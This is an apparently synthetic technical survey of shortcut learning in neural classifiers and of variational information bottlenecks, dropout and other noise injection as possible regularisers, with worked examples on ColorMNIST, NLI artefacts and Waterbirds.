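# Stochastic bottlenecks and noise injection as regularisers against dataset shortcuts

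## Dataset shortcuts and why noise might discourage them

A neural network classifier learns to assign labels to inputs, such as diagnoses to X-rays, by adjusting its internal weights until its errors on labelled examples are small. This procedure doesn't determine which properties of the input the network uses. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network can identify cows by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that miss a cow standing on a beach. It also describes a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on X-rays from new ones. The detector had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

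One proposed remedy is to put noise inside the network. Ordinarily, a layer passes on a fixed list of numbers that represents the input. In a *stochastic bottleneck*, the layer computes a probability distribution from the input and passes on a random draw from it, and training usually adds a penalty for the amount of information that gets through. This limit is meant to make the network keep the properties of the input that matter. But the network may also keep the shortcut, because the shortcut is often the most useful information by every measure available during training.

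### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a network might learn by which data they fail on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut rule works on both and fails only on *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data, which comes from a different distribution than the training data. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons by position, because the stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left. More test images of the same kind could not have revealed this, because position and shape predicted the same label in all of them.

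A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions that matter later. It is also called a "spurious feature" or, when it results from how people built the data, a "dataset artefact". A *core feature* is one whose link to the label holds across the conditions of interest. A *redundant feature* adds no accuracy on the training distribution once the other features are in use. Redundancy depends only on the training data, so both shortcuts and core features can be redundant.

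The standard laboratory example of a dataset shortcut is ColorMNIST, which Martin Arjovsky and three co-authors built for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1. A random quarter of the labels are then deliberately flipped, so the shape of the digit predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy. Each image is coloured red or green so that the colour usually matches the label in training but rarely does at test. The original has two training sets, with 80% and 90% agreement between colour and label. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) uses a simpler version with a single training distribution at 90% and a test distribution at 10%. In this version, a classifier that uses only colour scores 90% in training and 10% at test, while one that uses only the digit's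 shape scores 75% on both.

Now suppose a classifier uses both colour and digit. Colour is right nine times for every time it is wrong, and the digit only three times, so when they indicate different labels, the odds favour colour by three to one. The best guess therefore always follows colour, and accuracy stays at 90%. On the training distribution, using the digit as well would improve the classifier's confidence estimates but would not change any of its predictions.

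*Plain training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), means minimising the average loss on the training data with no added measure against shortcuts. In the original experiment it gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% at test. The same procedure on greyscale copies of the images reached 73.0% at test, so the digit can be learned without colour. Pal and colleagues varied how often colour agreed with the label. At 50% agreement, which makes colour useless, plain training scored 73.8% on OOD data. Its score fell to 66.7% at 70% agreement, 27.3% at 90%, and zero at 100%.

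### Artefacts in text

The shortcuts in the second running example arose by accident. In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large NLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, noticed that the workers had fallen into habits. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote a contradiction by inserting "not" (she is not taking money for her sticks) and a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose (she sells them to provide for her family).

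A *hypothesis-only classifier*, a model that sees only the second sentence of each pair, can measure such habits. It should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI, but a simple bag-of-words classifier scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a successor dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53% against a baseline of 35%. Negation words are associated with contradiction, generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment, and longer hypotheses with the neutral label. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the artefact consists of many weak cues rather than a single strong one as in ColorMNIST.

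NLI models that see both sentences also benefit from the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second.

Artefacts like these also appear in inference data written by language models instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers succeed on such data, and that a classifier trained on one model's sentences transfers better to another model's than to SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), contradictions were the class most exposed to such artefacts, with the hypothesis-only model averaging 0.84 confidence on them, compared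 with 0.62 on neutral sentences and 0.58 on entailments.

Shortcuts are harder to separate from the task in text than in coloured digits. "Animal" is a cue for entailment partly because a dog is an animal, and recognising that is part of the task. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) note in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* that, in general, a hypothesis-only model can use information the full task also needs, so a remedy that removes it can hurt performance.

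### Measuring the damage

When a shortcut reverses at test time, as in ColorMNIST, accuracy on OOD data is the natural measure. Often the training data contain a few examples that go against the shortcut, and one can measure accuracy on those instead. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's lowest accuracy across groups defined by each combination of label and shortcut value.

Two image benchmarks recur in this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly the matching one. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces; the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, since few of the men are blond. Sagawa and colleagues also grouped MultiNLI by the presence of a negation word. Plain training gave these results:

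| Benchmark | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training data, even for the worst group. They had memorised the exceptions without learning a rule that covers them.

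Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on a network's initial weights. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned standard networks, whereas Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained from scratch and got only 32.2% on Waterbirds and 50.5% on CelebA. A remedy's score is therefore of little use unless it is compared with plain training in the same set-up.

### Why plain training takes the shortcut

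In ColorMNIST, colour has higher *predictivity* than digit shape, meaning that it indicates the right label more often in training. This partly explains why models rely on colour, since a procedure that rewards training accuracy will favour the more predictive feature.

Predictivity alone cannot explain why networks favour shortcuts, because they also favour some that predict worse than the core feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish predictivity from *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. They generated artificial data with two features hidden in 100-dimensional vectors. The core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64-fold relative to the core feature, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would,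 and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. Size alone could produce the bias in images, where a standard vision network relied on the larger of two coloured objects even when the smaller one was more predictive. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat.

In a related tendency called *simplicity bias*, networks learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier cases in which networks relied on a feature linearly related to the label instead of a more predictive one related to it nonlinearly.

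A feature that the network learns early can remain preferred because the training signal fades as the network fits the examples. Suppose there are two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and the network outputs a score *f* whose sign is its answer. The usual loss on an example with label *y* is log(1 + exp(−*yf*)), and the example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(*yf*)). At the start of training, *yf* is near zero and this factor is about one half. Once some feature has pushed *yf* up to 4, the factor is about 0.018, so the network learns almost nothing more from that example, including about features it has not yet learned.

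This is called *gradient starvation*, a name that comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues, shows formally that in a linearised model with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The paper illustrates this with a small network that classifies points in a plane. When neither axis alone separated the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both. Shifting the points slightly made the horizontal axis sufficient, and the network then used only that axis. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not restore the curved boundary.

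Gradient starvation should be more severe the better the shortcut predicts the label. On ColorMNIST, a network that has fitted colour as well as possible is 90% confident in its predictions, so it makes confident errors on the 10% of images where colour and label disagree. These errors still produce a gradient toward learning the digit, with a calculated strength of 36% of its initial value. If colour and label agreed on 99% of images, this would fall to about 4%.

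LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network without linearising it. A nonlinear rule sets the true label based on whether two input coordinates agree, while a third coordinate matches the label on most examples. The network learns the third coordinate first and exponentially fast. This creates large margins that slow all further learning, so the true rule stays suppressed even with enough data to learn it if the shortcut were absent. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and to zero on the rest. The proof requires the share of examples that contradict the shortcut to shrink toward zero as the inputs grow. For a constant share, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule in a separate set of units without forgetting the shortcut.

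### Two guesses about noise

Reasoning about noise requires two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a variable *Y* with probabilities *p*(*y*), it is H(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*). The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. *Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, I(*Z*;*Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*Z*), where H(*Y*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains when *Z* is known. If *X* is the input, *Z* the representation and *Y* the label, then I(*X*;*Z*) is how much information the representation retains about the input, and I(*Z*;*Y*) is how much information it contains about the label. The variational information bottleneck, the best-known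 stochastic bottleneck, trades off I(*X*;*Z*) against I(*Z*;*Y*).

The question is whether sampling the representation from a learned distribution shifts a classifier to core features, and whether it does so better than dropout, an older technique that switches off random units during training and needs less computation. One intuition is that noise limits how much information the representation can carry, so the network discards surplus features, including the shortcut. A competing intuition is that noise makes each feature unreliable, so the network has to keep several, including the core feature. The second intuition comes from the dropout literature, beginning with *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) describes dropout as pushing each unit toward a feature that helps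 whether or not other features are present.

There is reason to doubt the first intuition, because accuracy on ColorMNIST doesn't require the digit, and shortcuts tend to compress well. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones after adding a small white patch to every training image of an even digit. Their estimate of I(*X*;*Z*) rose at first, then dropped sharply as the network came to rely on the patch, and it settled lower when the patch was more reliable. The estimate is an upper bound for idealised, infinitely wide networks, but the direction makes sense because the presence or absence of a patch takes very little information to encode.

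Limiting what a network can fit may also hurt accuracy on the examples that contradict the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights until their networks could no longer memorise the whole training set. Under standard training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy barely changed. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so they have little effect on the average loss. When the same penalty was combined with an objective that minimises the loss on the worst group, worst-group accuracy was 84.6%. Training a bottleneck on average loss likewise favours the common groups over the rare one.

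Dropout's failure in Pezeshki's two-dimensional example counts against the second intuition, though one toy problem does not settle much. Where the noise enters also seems to matter. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that networks trained on a two-class version of ColorMNIST learn colour early and the digit only later. Adding Gaussian noise to the input images increased the networks' reliance on colour, while training on smaller batches, which makes the weight updates noisier, reduced it.

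## How to build a stochastic bottleneck

The standard design is the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alemi, Fischer and colleagues introduced in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016). It builds on the work of Naftali Tishby and colleagues, who proposed in 1999 to choose the representation *Z* that maximises I(*Z*;*Y*) − β I(*X*;*Z*), where β sets how heavily information about the input is penalised. Computing the two mutual informations exactly is practical only in special cases, such as discrete or Gaussian variables. VIB replaces each with a bound, so that a neural network can be trained on the objective by gradient descent.

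### From input to loss

For each training example, the computation has four steps:

1. An *encoder* network takes the input *x* and outputs 2*K* numbers, where *K* is the width of the bottleneck. The first *K* are means μ. The other *K* pass through the softplus function, log(1 + exp(*a*)), which makes them positive, and serve as standard deviations σ.
2. The layer draws *K* independent numbers ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and computes *z* = μ + σε in each dimension.
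3. A classifier computes a probability *q*(*y*|*z*) for each label from *z* alone.
4. The loss is −log *q*(*y*|*z*) + β KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *r*(*z*)).

The first term of the loss is the usual *cross-entropy*, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The second is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. KL(*p* ‖ *r*) is the average of log(*p*/*r*) over draws from *p*. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Here *p*(*z*|*x*) is the distribution the encoder produces for the input *x*, and *r*(*z*) is a fixed distribution called the *prior*, usually a standard normal in every dimension.

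Step 2 uses the *reparameterisation trick*. Gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the encoder's weights, but gradients can't pass through a direct random draw. Writing the draw as μ + σε puts all the randomness into ε, which doesn't depend on the weights. The derivative of *z* is then 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ, and a single draw per example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

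At test time, the simplest option is to switch off the noise and pass on *z* = μ. The alternative is to draw several samples and average the classifier's probabilities. Alemi and colleagues averaged 12 samples, and using μ instead made no noticeable difference in their tests of robustness to adversarially altered images.

Their network for MNIST had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a bottleneck of width 256 and a single linear layer as the classifier. With β = 0.001 it misclassified 1.13% of the test digits, compared with 1.38% for a plain network and 1.34% for one with dropout. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so these small gains show that the layer works as an ordinary regulariser, but not whether it reduces reliance on shortcuts.

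### Why the loss limits information

The exact rate, I(*X*;*Z*), is the average over inputs of KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)), where *p*(*z*) is the mixture of the encoder's distributions over all inputs. Recomputing this mixture after every weight update would be too expensive, so VIB uses the prior *r*(*z*) in its place. To see what the substitution does, split the logarithm:

log [*p*(*z*|*x*) / *r*(*z*)] = log [*p*(*z*|*x*) / *p*(*z*)] + log [*p*(*z*) / *r*(*z*)]

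Averaging both sides over inputs and draws gives

average KL term = I(*X*;*Z*) + KL(*p*(*z*) ‖ *r*(*z*)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the KL term is an upper bound on the rate. The bound is exact when the prior matches the mixture.

The label term works the same way. The ideal classifier would output the true probabilities *p*(*y*|*z*), and the actual one outputs *q*(*y*|*z*). Averaging the cross-entropy gives

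average cross-entropy = H(*Y*|*Z*) + average KL(*p*(*y*|*z*) ‖ *q*(*y*|*z*)).

Since I(*Z*;*Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*Z*), the representation *Z* contains at least H(*Y*) minus the cross-entropy in information about the label. H(*Y*) depends only on the data, so lowering the cross-entropy raises this lower bound. On ColorMNIST, for example, H(*Y*) is about 0.69 nats, and a well-calibrated classifier that uses only colour has a cross-entropy of 0.33 nats. Its representation therefore contains at least 0.37 nats of information about the label.

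Tavakoli and Bose (2026) combine the two identities in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* to show that the average VIB loss is at least H(*Y*|*Z*) + β I(*X*;*Z*), with equality only if both the classifier and the prior are exact. So if the KL term is low, little information passed through the bottleneck, but a high KL term may just mean that the prior fits badly.

An extra nat in the KL term lowers the total loss only if it reduces the cross-entropy by more than β nats. At β = 0.001 this threshold is very low, so encoding almost any feature that helps on the training data will lower the loss.

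### A single dimension

With a standard normal prior, the KL term for one dimension is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

and the total is the sum over dimensions. Suppose that one dimension encodes the colour of a ColorMNIST digit, with mean 2 for red and −2 for green.

If σ = 0.1, the KL term is 3.81 nats. Nearly all draws for red images fall between 1.7 and 2.3, so the classifier can read the colour without error. μ could even encode finer distinctions, such as between two shades of red. If σ = 1, the KL term falls to 2 nats. The draws for red now mostly fall between 0 and 4, so the classifier usually reads the colour correctly but gets it wrong for the 2.3% of draws that are negative. If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the KL term is zero and the classifier receives only noise.

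A choice between two colours carries at most 0.69 nats, so at σ = 1 the KL term overstates the rate by at least 1.3 nats. The encoder can reduce this excess without making the colour harder to read, because readability depends only on the ratio *s* = μ/σ. For a given ratio, the KL term is smallest at σ² = 1/(1 + *s*²), where it equals ½ ln(1 + *s*²). This minimum is 0.80 nats for a ratio of 2, with μ = 0.89 and σ = 0.45, and 3.00 nats for a ratio of 20, as in the first case. The tenfold increase in the ratio adds only about 2.2 nats because the minimum grows with the logarithm of the ratio.

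The KL term's derivative is μ with respect to the mean and σ − 1/σ with respect to the standard deviation, so minimising it pushes every mean toward 0 and every standard deviation toward 1. The push on σ is strong when there is little noise: at σ = 0.1 the derivative is −9.9. The cross-entropy opposes this only in dimensions where noise hurts the predictions. A dimension that doesn't help the classifier drifts to μ = 0 and σ = 1, where its KL term is zero.

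### Settings

Most designs put the stochastic bottleneck just before the final classifier. For ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Alemi and colleagues ran each image through a frozen, pretrained network and fed the 1,536 numbers from its second-to-last layer to their encoder, bottleneck and classifier. For text, *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) puts the bottleneck between the sentence representation from BERT, a pretrained language model, and the classifier, and trains BERT along with it. A bottleneck on top of a frozen network can only select among features that already exist, but if the whole network is trained, the penalty can also change which features the lower layers compute.

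**Width.** The width *K* and the weight β need tuning together because both limit the rate. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried widths from 12 to 384 for BERT's 768-dimensional representation. Alemi and colleagues used 256 for MNIST and 1,024 for ImageNet, and MNIST accuracy was clearly worse at a width of 2. In principle, a generous width does little harm, since unused dimensions add nothing to the rate. But Samaddar, Madireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck*, argue that in practice a large *K* lets in irrelevant information and a small one limits what the model can learn. Their encoder also predicts how many dimensions each input needs and sets the rest to zero.

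Useful values of the weight β vary by orders of magnitude. The best results came between 0.001 and 0.01 on MNIST and at 0.01 on ImageNet, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues searched between 0.000001 and 0.0001. β must stay below 1 because the representation can't contain more information about the label than about the input. At β ≥ 1, each nat of information kept about the input raises the penalty by at least as much as it could lower the prediction loss, so a constant representation is optimal.

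Noisy labels lower this limit. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) trained VIB to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart after flipping 20% of the labels. They put β on the label term, so their values are the reciprocals of those used here. In the convention used here, the network learned nothing when β was above about 0.31, and accuracy rose sharply just below that. This is close to the theoretical value for a case analysed by Tavakoli and Bose, in which the input determines a fair binary label and noise then flips it with probability *p*. In that case, some information is worth keeping whenever β is below (1 − 2*p*)², which is 0.36 for *p* = 0.2.

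Nobody can determine the right β from the data in advance, so people usually train a separate network for each of several values. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (2024) uses less compute by covering many values of β in a single training run through a closed-form rescaling. Its guarantee holds for an approximation of the classification loss.

**Schedule.** Many implementations start with a small β and raise it during training, so that the encoder finds useful features before the penalty takes full effect. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiplied the starting value by the current epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and capped the result at 1. A run that starts at 0.0001 would reach 0.0025 by epoch 25, so holding β constant at the reported starting value would not reproduce their schedule.

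Most evidence on schedules comes from *variational autoencoders* (VAEs), which use the same kind of sampled layer but reconstruct the input instead of predicting a label. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) reports that raising the weight over the first ten epochs did not keep the layer from becoming pure noise, but a sufficiently slow increase did. The best schedule differed between datasets and architectures. According to *Cyclical Annealing Schedule* (2019), starting the weight near zero tends to make the encoder's distributions shrink to single points. The paper proposes repeating the increase in several cycles as a remedy.

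A standard normal prior is simple, but a prior fitted to the encoder's output gives a tighter bound on the rate. Tavakoli and Bose recompute the prior's mean and variance from each training batch. Their KL term therefore only approximates a bound during training, so they refit the prior on the training inputs and freeze it before measuring the rate.

The initial noise level is also a design choice. For MNIST, Alemi and colleagues subtracted 5 inside the softplus function, so σ started at about 0.007 and the network began almost deterministic. At that level, each dimension adds about 4.5 nats to the KL penalty even with a mean of zero, and 256 dimensions add about 1,150 nats. For ImageNet, they started σ near 1.

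**Number of samples.** Training usually uses one draw per example, though Samaddar and colleagues used ten. Extra draws take little compute when the bottleneck is near the end of the network, because only the layers above it have to run again. At test time, Alemi and colleagues found that averaging 12 draws worked better than a single draw at intermediate values of β. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues say in their main text that they use the mean, but in their appendix that they average five draws.

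The choice matters for any claim about what the bottleneck removed, because the rate applies to the noisy *z*, not the mean. Suppose the mean is 0.1 for red images and −0.1 for green ones, with σ = 1. The rate is then 0.005 nats, and a single draw carries almost no information about the colour. But the means still separate the colours perfectly, so a new classifier trained on them could recover the shortcut.

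### How the layer fails

When β is too small, the layer becomes nearly deterministic, because reducing σ lowers the cross-entropy wherever noise causes errors and the KL penalty is too weak to counteract this. Alemi et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. both saw σ approach zero at low β, along with a widening gap between training and test performance. A KL term, or rate, in the thousands of bits is also a sign that the layer is not working as a bottleneck. On ImageNet, the rate was over 10,000 bits at β = 0 and about 45 bits at β = 0.01, yet accuracy was slightly higher at the lower rate (80.12% against 78.87%).

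When β is too large, every dimension collapses to the prior. The KL term goes to zero, the classifier receives only noise that doesn't depend on the input, and accuracy falls to chance. This is called *posterior collapse* in the VAE literature (*Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, 2023). The collapse can be abrupt. In the linear models of *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026), the encoder's response to its input shrank to zero as soon as β exceeded 1.

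Alemi and colleagues used a bottleneck of width 2 and plotted the distribution for each test digit as an ellipse. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them and the classes began to overlap. Past a critical value of β, the bottleneck kept almost no information about the class. At width 256, classification error rose sharply at a β of about 0.01, where the rate fell below the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten classes apart, but at width 2 the network still predicted well at a β of 0.1. MNIST labels contain little noise, so in theory information should be worth keeping at values of β much closer to 1. The practical limit evidently depends on the network and its training as well as on the data.

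Some dimensions can collapse before others. For Gaussian data, where an exact solution exists, the optimal bottleneck stops encoding each independent direction of the input when β exceeds that direction's squared correlation with the label. A few dimensions with zero KL are therefore normal, and logging the KL of each dimension distinguishes this from total collapse.

One way to avoid collapse is to train the features first and compress them afterwards. Tavakoli and Bose trained an image classifier without any penalty, froze it, and then trained a small bottleneck on its output for each of eight values of β. Accuracy averaged 65.6% over those values and four image datasets, compared with 57.3% for VIBs trained end to end. Most of the difference came from strong compression, where the VIBs collapsed. But this design is poorly suited to removing shortcuts, because its bottleneck receives only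 the frozen classifier's ten class probabilities. If the classifier relied on a shortcut, those probabilities already combine the shortcut with everything else.

The third failure occurs when there is noise but no KL term. Suppose σ is fixed at 1 and the means are 2 and −2. If the encoder multiplies its means by ten and the classifier divides its weights by ten, the average scores stay the same but their noise is ten times smaller. Cross-entropy doesn't penalise this, so the means can grow until the noise is negligible. A KL term would penalise it, reaching 200 nats at means of ±20. If the network also controls σ, it can shrink the noise directly, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues note that at β = 0 their layer reduces to a deterministic one.

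*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) deliberately uses this growth. Its encoder's output tends to shrink toward zero variance, and fixed Gaussian noise forces the variance back up. If the noise instead scales with the signal, the signal can't outgrow it. In *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025), the noise in each channel is proportional to how widely that channel's values vary within the batch.

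### Three variants

**Information dropout** multiplies each unit's activation by noise instead of adding noise to it. In *Information Dropout*, Achille and Soatto (2016) compute ordinary activations *f*(*x*) and pass on *z* = ε*f*(*x*), where ln ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation α(*x*). The network sets α for each unit and input. If ε were randomly either zero or a fixed constant, the layer would be ordinary dropout.

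The penalty depends on the activation function. For rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs, Achille and Soatto use a prior that is uniform on a logarithmic scale. The KL term for an active unit is then −ln α(*x*) plus a constant, so halving α adds 0.69 nats to the penalty whatever the size of the activation. Multiplying *f*(*x*) by ten does not improve the signal-to-noise ratio, because the noise grows by the same factor. For softplus units they use a log-normal prior, which gives a slightly longer formula. They also keep α below 0.7 because too much noise hurt generalisation. This limits the noise variance to about 1, the same as dropout with a drop probability of one half.

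Multiplicative noise cannot hide whether a ReLU unit is active, because an inactive unit's zero output stays zero under any noise, while an active unit's output stays positive. A shortcut such as a patch that is either present or absent could therefore be encoded in which units are active and pass through however large α is. Values of β are not directly comparable with those for VIB, because Achille and Soatto divide the KL term by the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, their β of 1 corresponds to about 0.00002 in the VIB loss.

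***Drop-Bottleneck*** (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) drops whole features, each feature *Xᵢ* with its own probability *pᵢ*. The layer sets dropped features to zero and passes the rest on, rescaled but without added noise. The rate penalty is Σ H(*Xᵢ*)(1 − *pᵢ*), so a feature with an entropy of 1 nat and a drop probability of 0.8 adds 0.2 nats. The sum is an upper bound on the rate because it counts information shared between features more than once.

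The drop probabilities are learned, like σ in VIB, but they are the same for every input. A yes-or-no drop has no useful derivative, so training uses a smooth approximation that yields values between zero and one. The penalty adjusts only the drop probabilities, while the prediction loss trains the features. At test time the layer keeps only the features whose drop probability is below one half, so the representation is deterministic and smaller. Kim and colleagues designed the method mainly to help reinforcement learning agents explore noisy environments, but they also tested it on images.

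**Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks** (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) keeps VIB's sampling step but lets the variance of the prior go to infinity. The mean then drops out of the KL term, leaving only −ln σ and a constant. The penalty in each dimension becomes max(0, *b* − ln σ), so extra noise stops lowering it once ln σ reaches the margin *b*. The method is easy to apply to some or all intermediate layers, and Yu and colleagues used it for pruning, adversarial defence, noisy labels and calibration.

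With this simplification, the penalty still encourages noise but no longer bounds the rate, so it can't limit information by itself. Because it doesn't penalise the mean, the encoder can set σ = 1 and then raise its means until the noise no longer matters. Any limit on the means has to come from elsewhere, such as a penalty on large weights.

| Method | What the next layer receives | Noise level varies by | Penalty per dimension |
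|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | μ + σε | Dimension and input | ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) |
| Information dropout, active ReLU | ε*f*(*x*) | Dimension and input | −ln α + constant |
| Drop-Bottleneck | The rescaled feature or zero | Dimension only | H(*Xᵢ*)(1 − *pᵢ*) |
| Yu and colleagues | μ + σε, then the activation function | Dimension and input | max(0, *b* − ln σ) |

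## How dropout and other fixed noise differ from learned noise

A VIB learns how much noise to add to each dimension. For most other noise in neural networks, people choose the form and strength in advance and treat every unit alike. This *fixed noise* needs no extra encoder or rate penalty, so a stochastic bottleneck is worth the added complexity only if learned noise counters shortcuts in a way that fixed noise can't.

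### Common kinds of fixed noise

*Dropout* sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability *p*, choosing afresh for each training example. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) used a rate of one half for hidden units. At test time it kept all the units and halved their outgoing weights, because twice as many units were active. Many implementations instead correct for this during training by dividing the surviving activations by 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.5, a unit with activation 2 then passes on either 0 or 4, which still averages 2. Typical rates have since fallen. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, note that BERT and the first vision transformers used 0.1 and that some later models use no dropout. They attribute the decline mainly to larger training sets, which are harder to overfit.

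*Additive Gaussian noise* replaces an activation *h* with *h* + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and the same variance σ² for every unit. *Multiplicative Gaussian noise* replaces it with *h*(1 + ε), so the noise grows with the activation. Dropout also multiplies *h* by a random factor, with mean 1 and variance *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the drop probability. For shortcuts, whether the noise is added or multiplied matters more than the shape of its distribution.

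*Mixout* acts on weights instead of activations, and only makes sense when fine-tuning a pretrained model. During training, it swaps each weight for its pretrained value with probability *p*. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who compared it with VIB, say its purpose is to keep the fine-tuned model close to its starting point. Mixout should therefore discourage a shortcut only if using the shortcut requires large changes to the pretrained weights.

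A *noise-injection node* is an extra unit whose value is a random number unrelated to the input. *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (Levi, Bloch and colleagues, 2022) connects this unit to the next layer through trainable weights, so the network can reduce the noise by shrinking those weights. The method falls between fixed and learned noise because the designer sets the variance of the random number, while training determines how much of it reaches the next layer. However, no penalty discourages the network from removing the noise altogether. At moderate noise strengths, the weights on the noise initially decay exponentially. At higher strengths, the loss rises sharply before recovering, and at still higher strengths the network learns nothing.

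Networks that could suppress the noise kept their accuracy on clean data. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, a convolutional network scored 91.0% both without noise and with a moderately strong noise node on the input. Training on images with noise the network could not remove gave about 84%. Results were mixed when Levi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and tested them on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. With strong noise nodes in every layer, a convolutional network scored 89.7%, compared with 83.8% with dropout, but a fully connected network scored 83.3%, compared with 87.5% with dropout. Levi and colleagues don't expect a general advantage on data that lie further from the training set and contain new correlations, as data with a reversed shortcut do.

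### Small noise penalises sensitivity

A short calculation shows what fixed noise does to the training objective. Let *f*(*h*) be the classifier's score as a function of one activation *h*, and let the loss be the squared error (*f* − *y*)². Now add noise ε with mean 0 and a small variance σ². To second order,

*f*(*h* + ε) ≈ *f* + ε*f*′ + ½ε²*f*″,

where *f*′ and *f*″ are the first and second derivatives. Put this into the loss and average over the noise. Terms proportional to ε disappear because the noise has mean zero, and ε² becomes σ²:

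average loss ≈ (*f* − *y*)² + σ²(*f*′)² + σ²(*f* − *y*)*f*″.

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises how strongly the score responds to the activation. The third can be positive or negative, but Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it doesn't affect the solution at this order. With plenty of data, a sufficiently flexible network outputs nearly the average target for each input, so the errors *f* − *y* almost cancel at every input and the third term shrinks to order σ⁴. Training with small noise is therefore equivalent to training without noise on the ordinary loss plus σ²(*f*′)².

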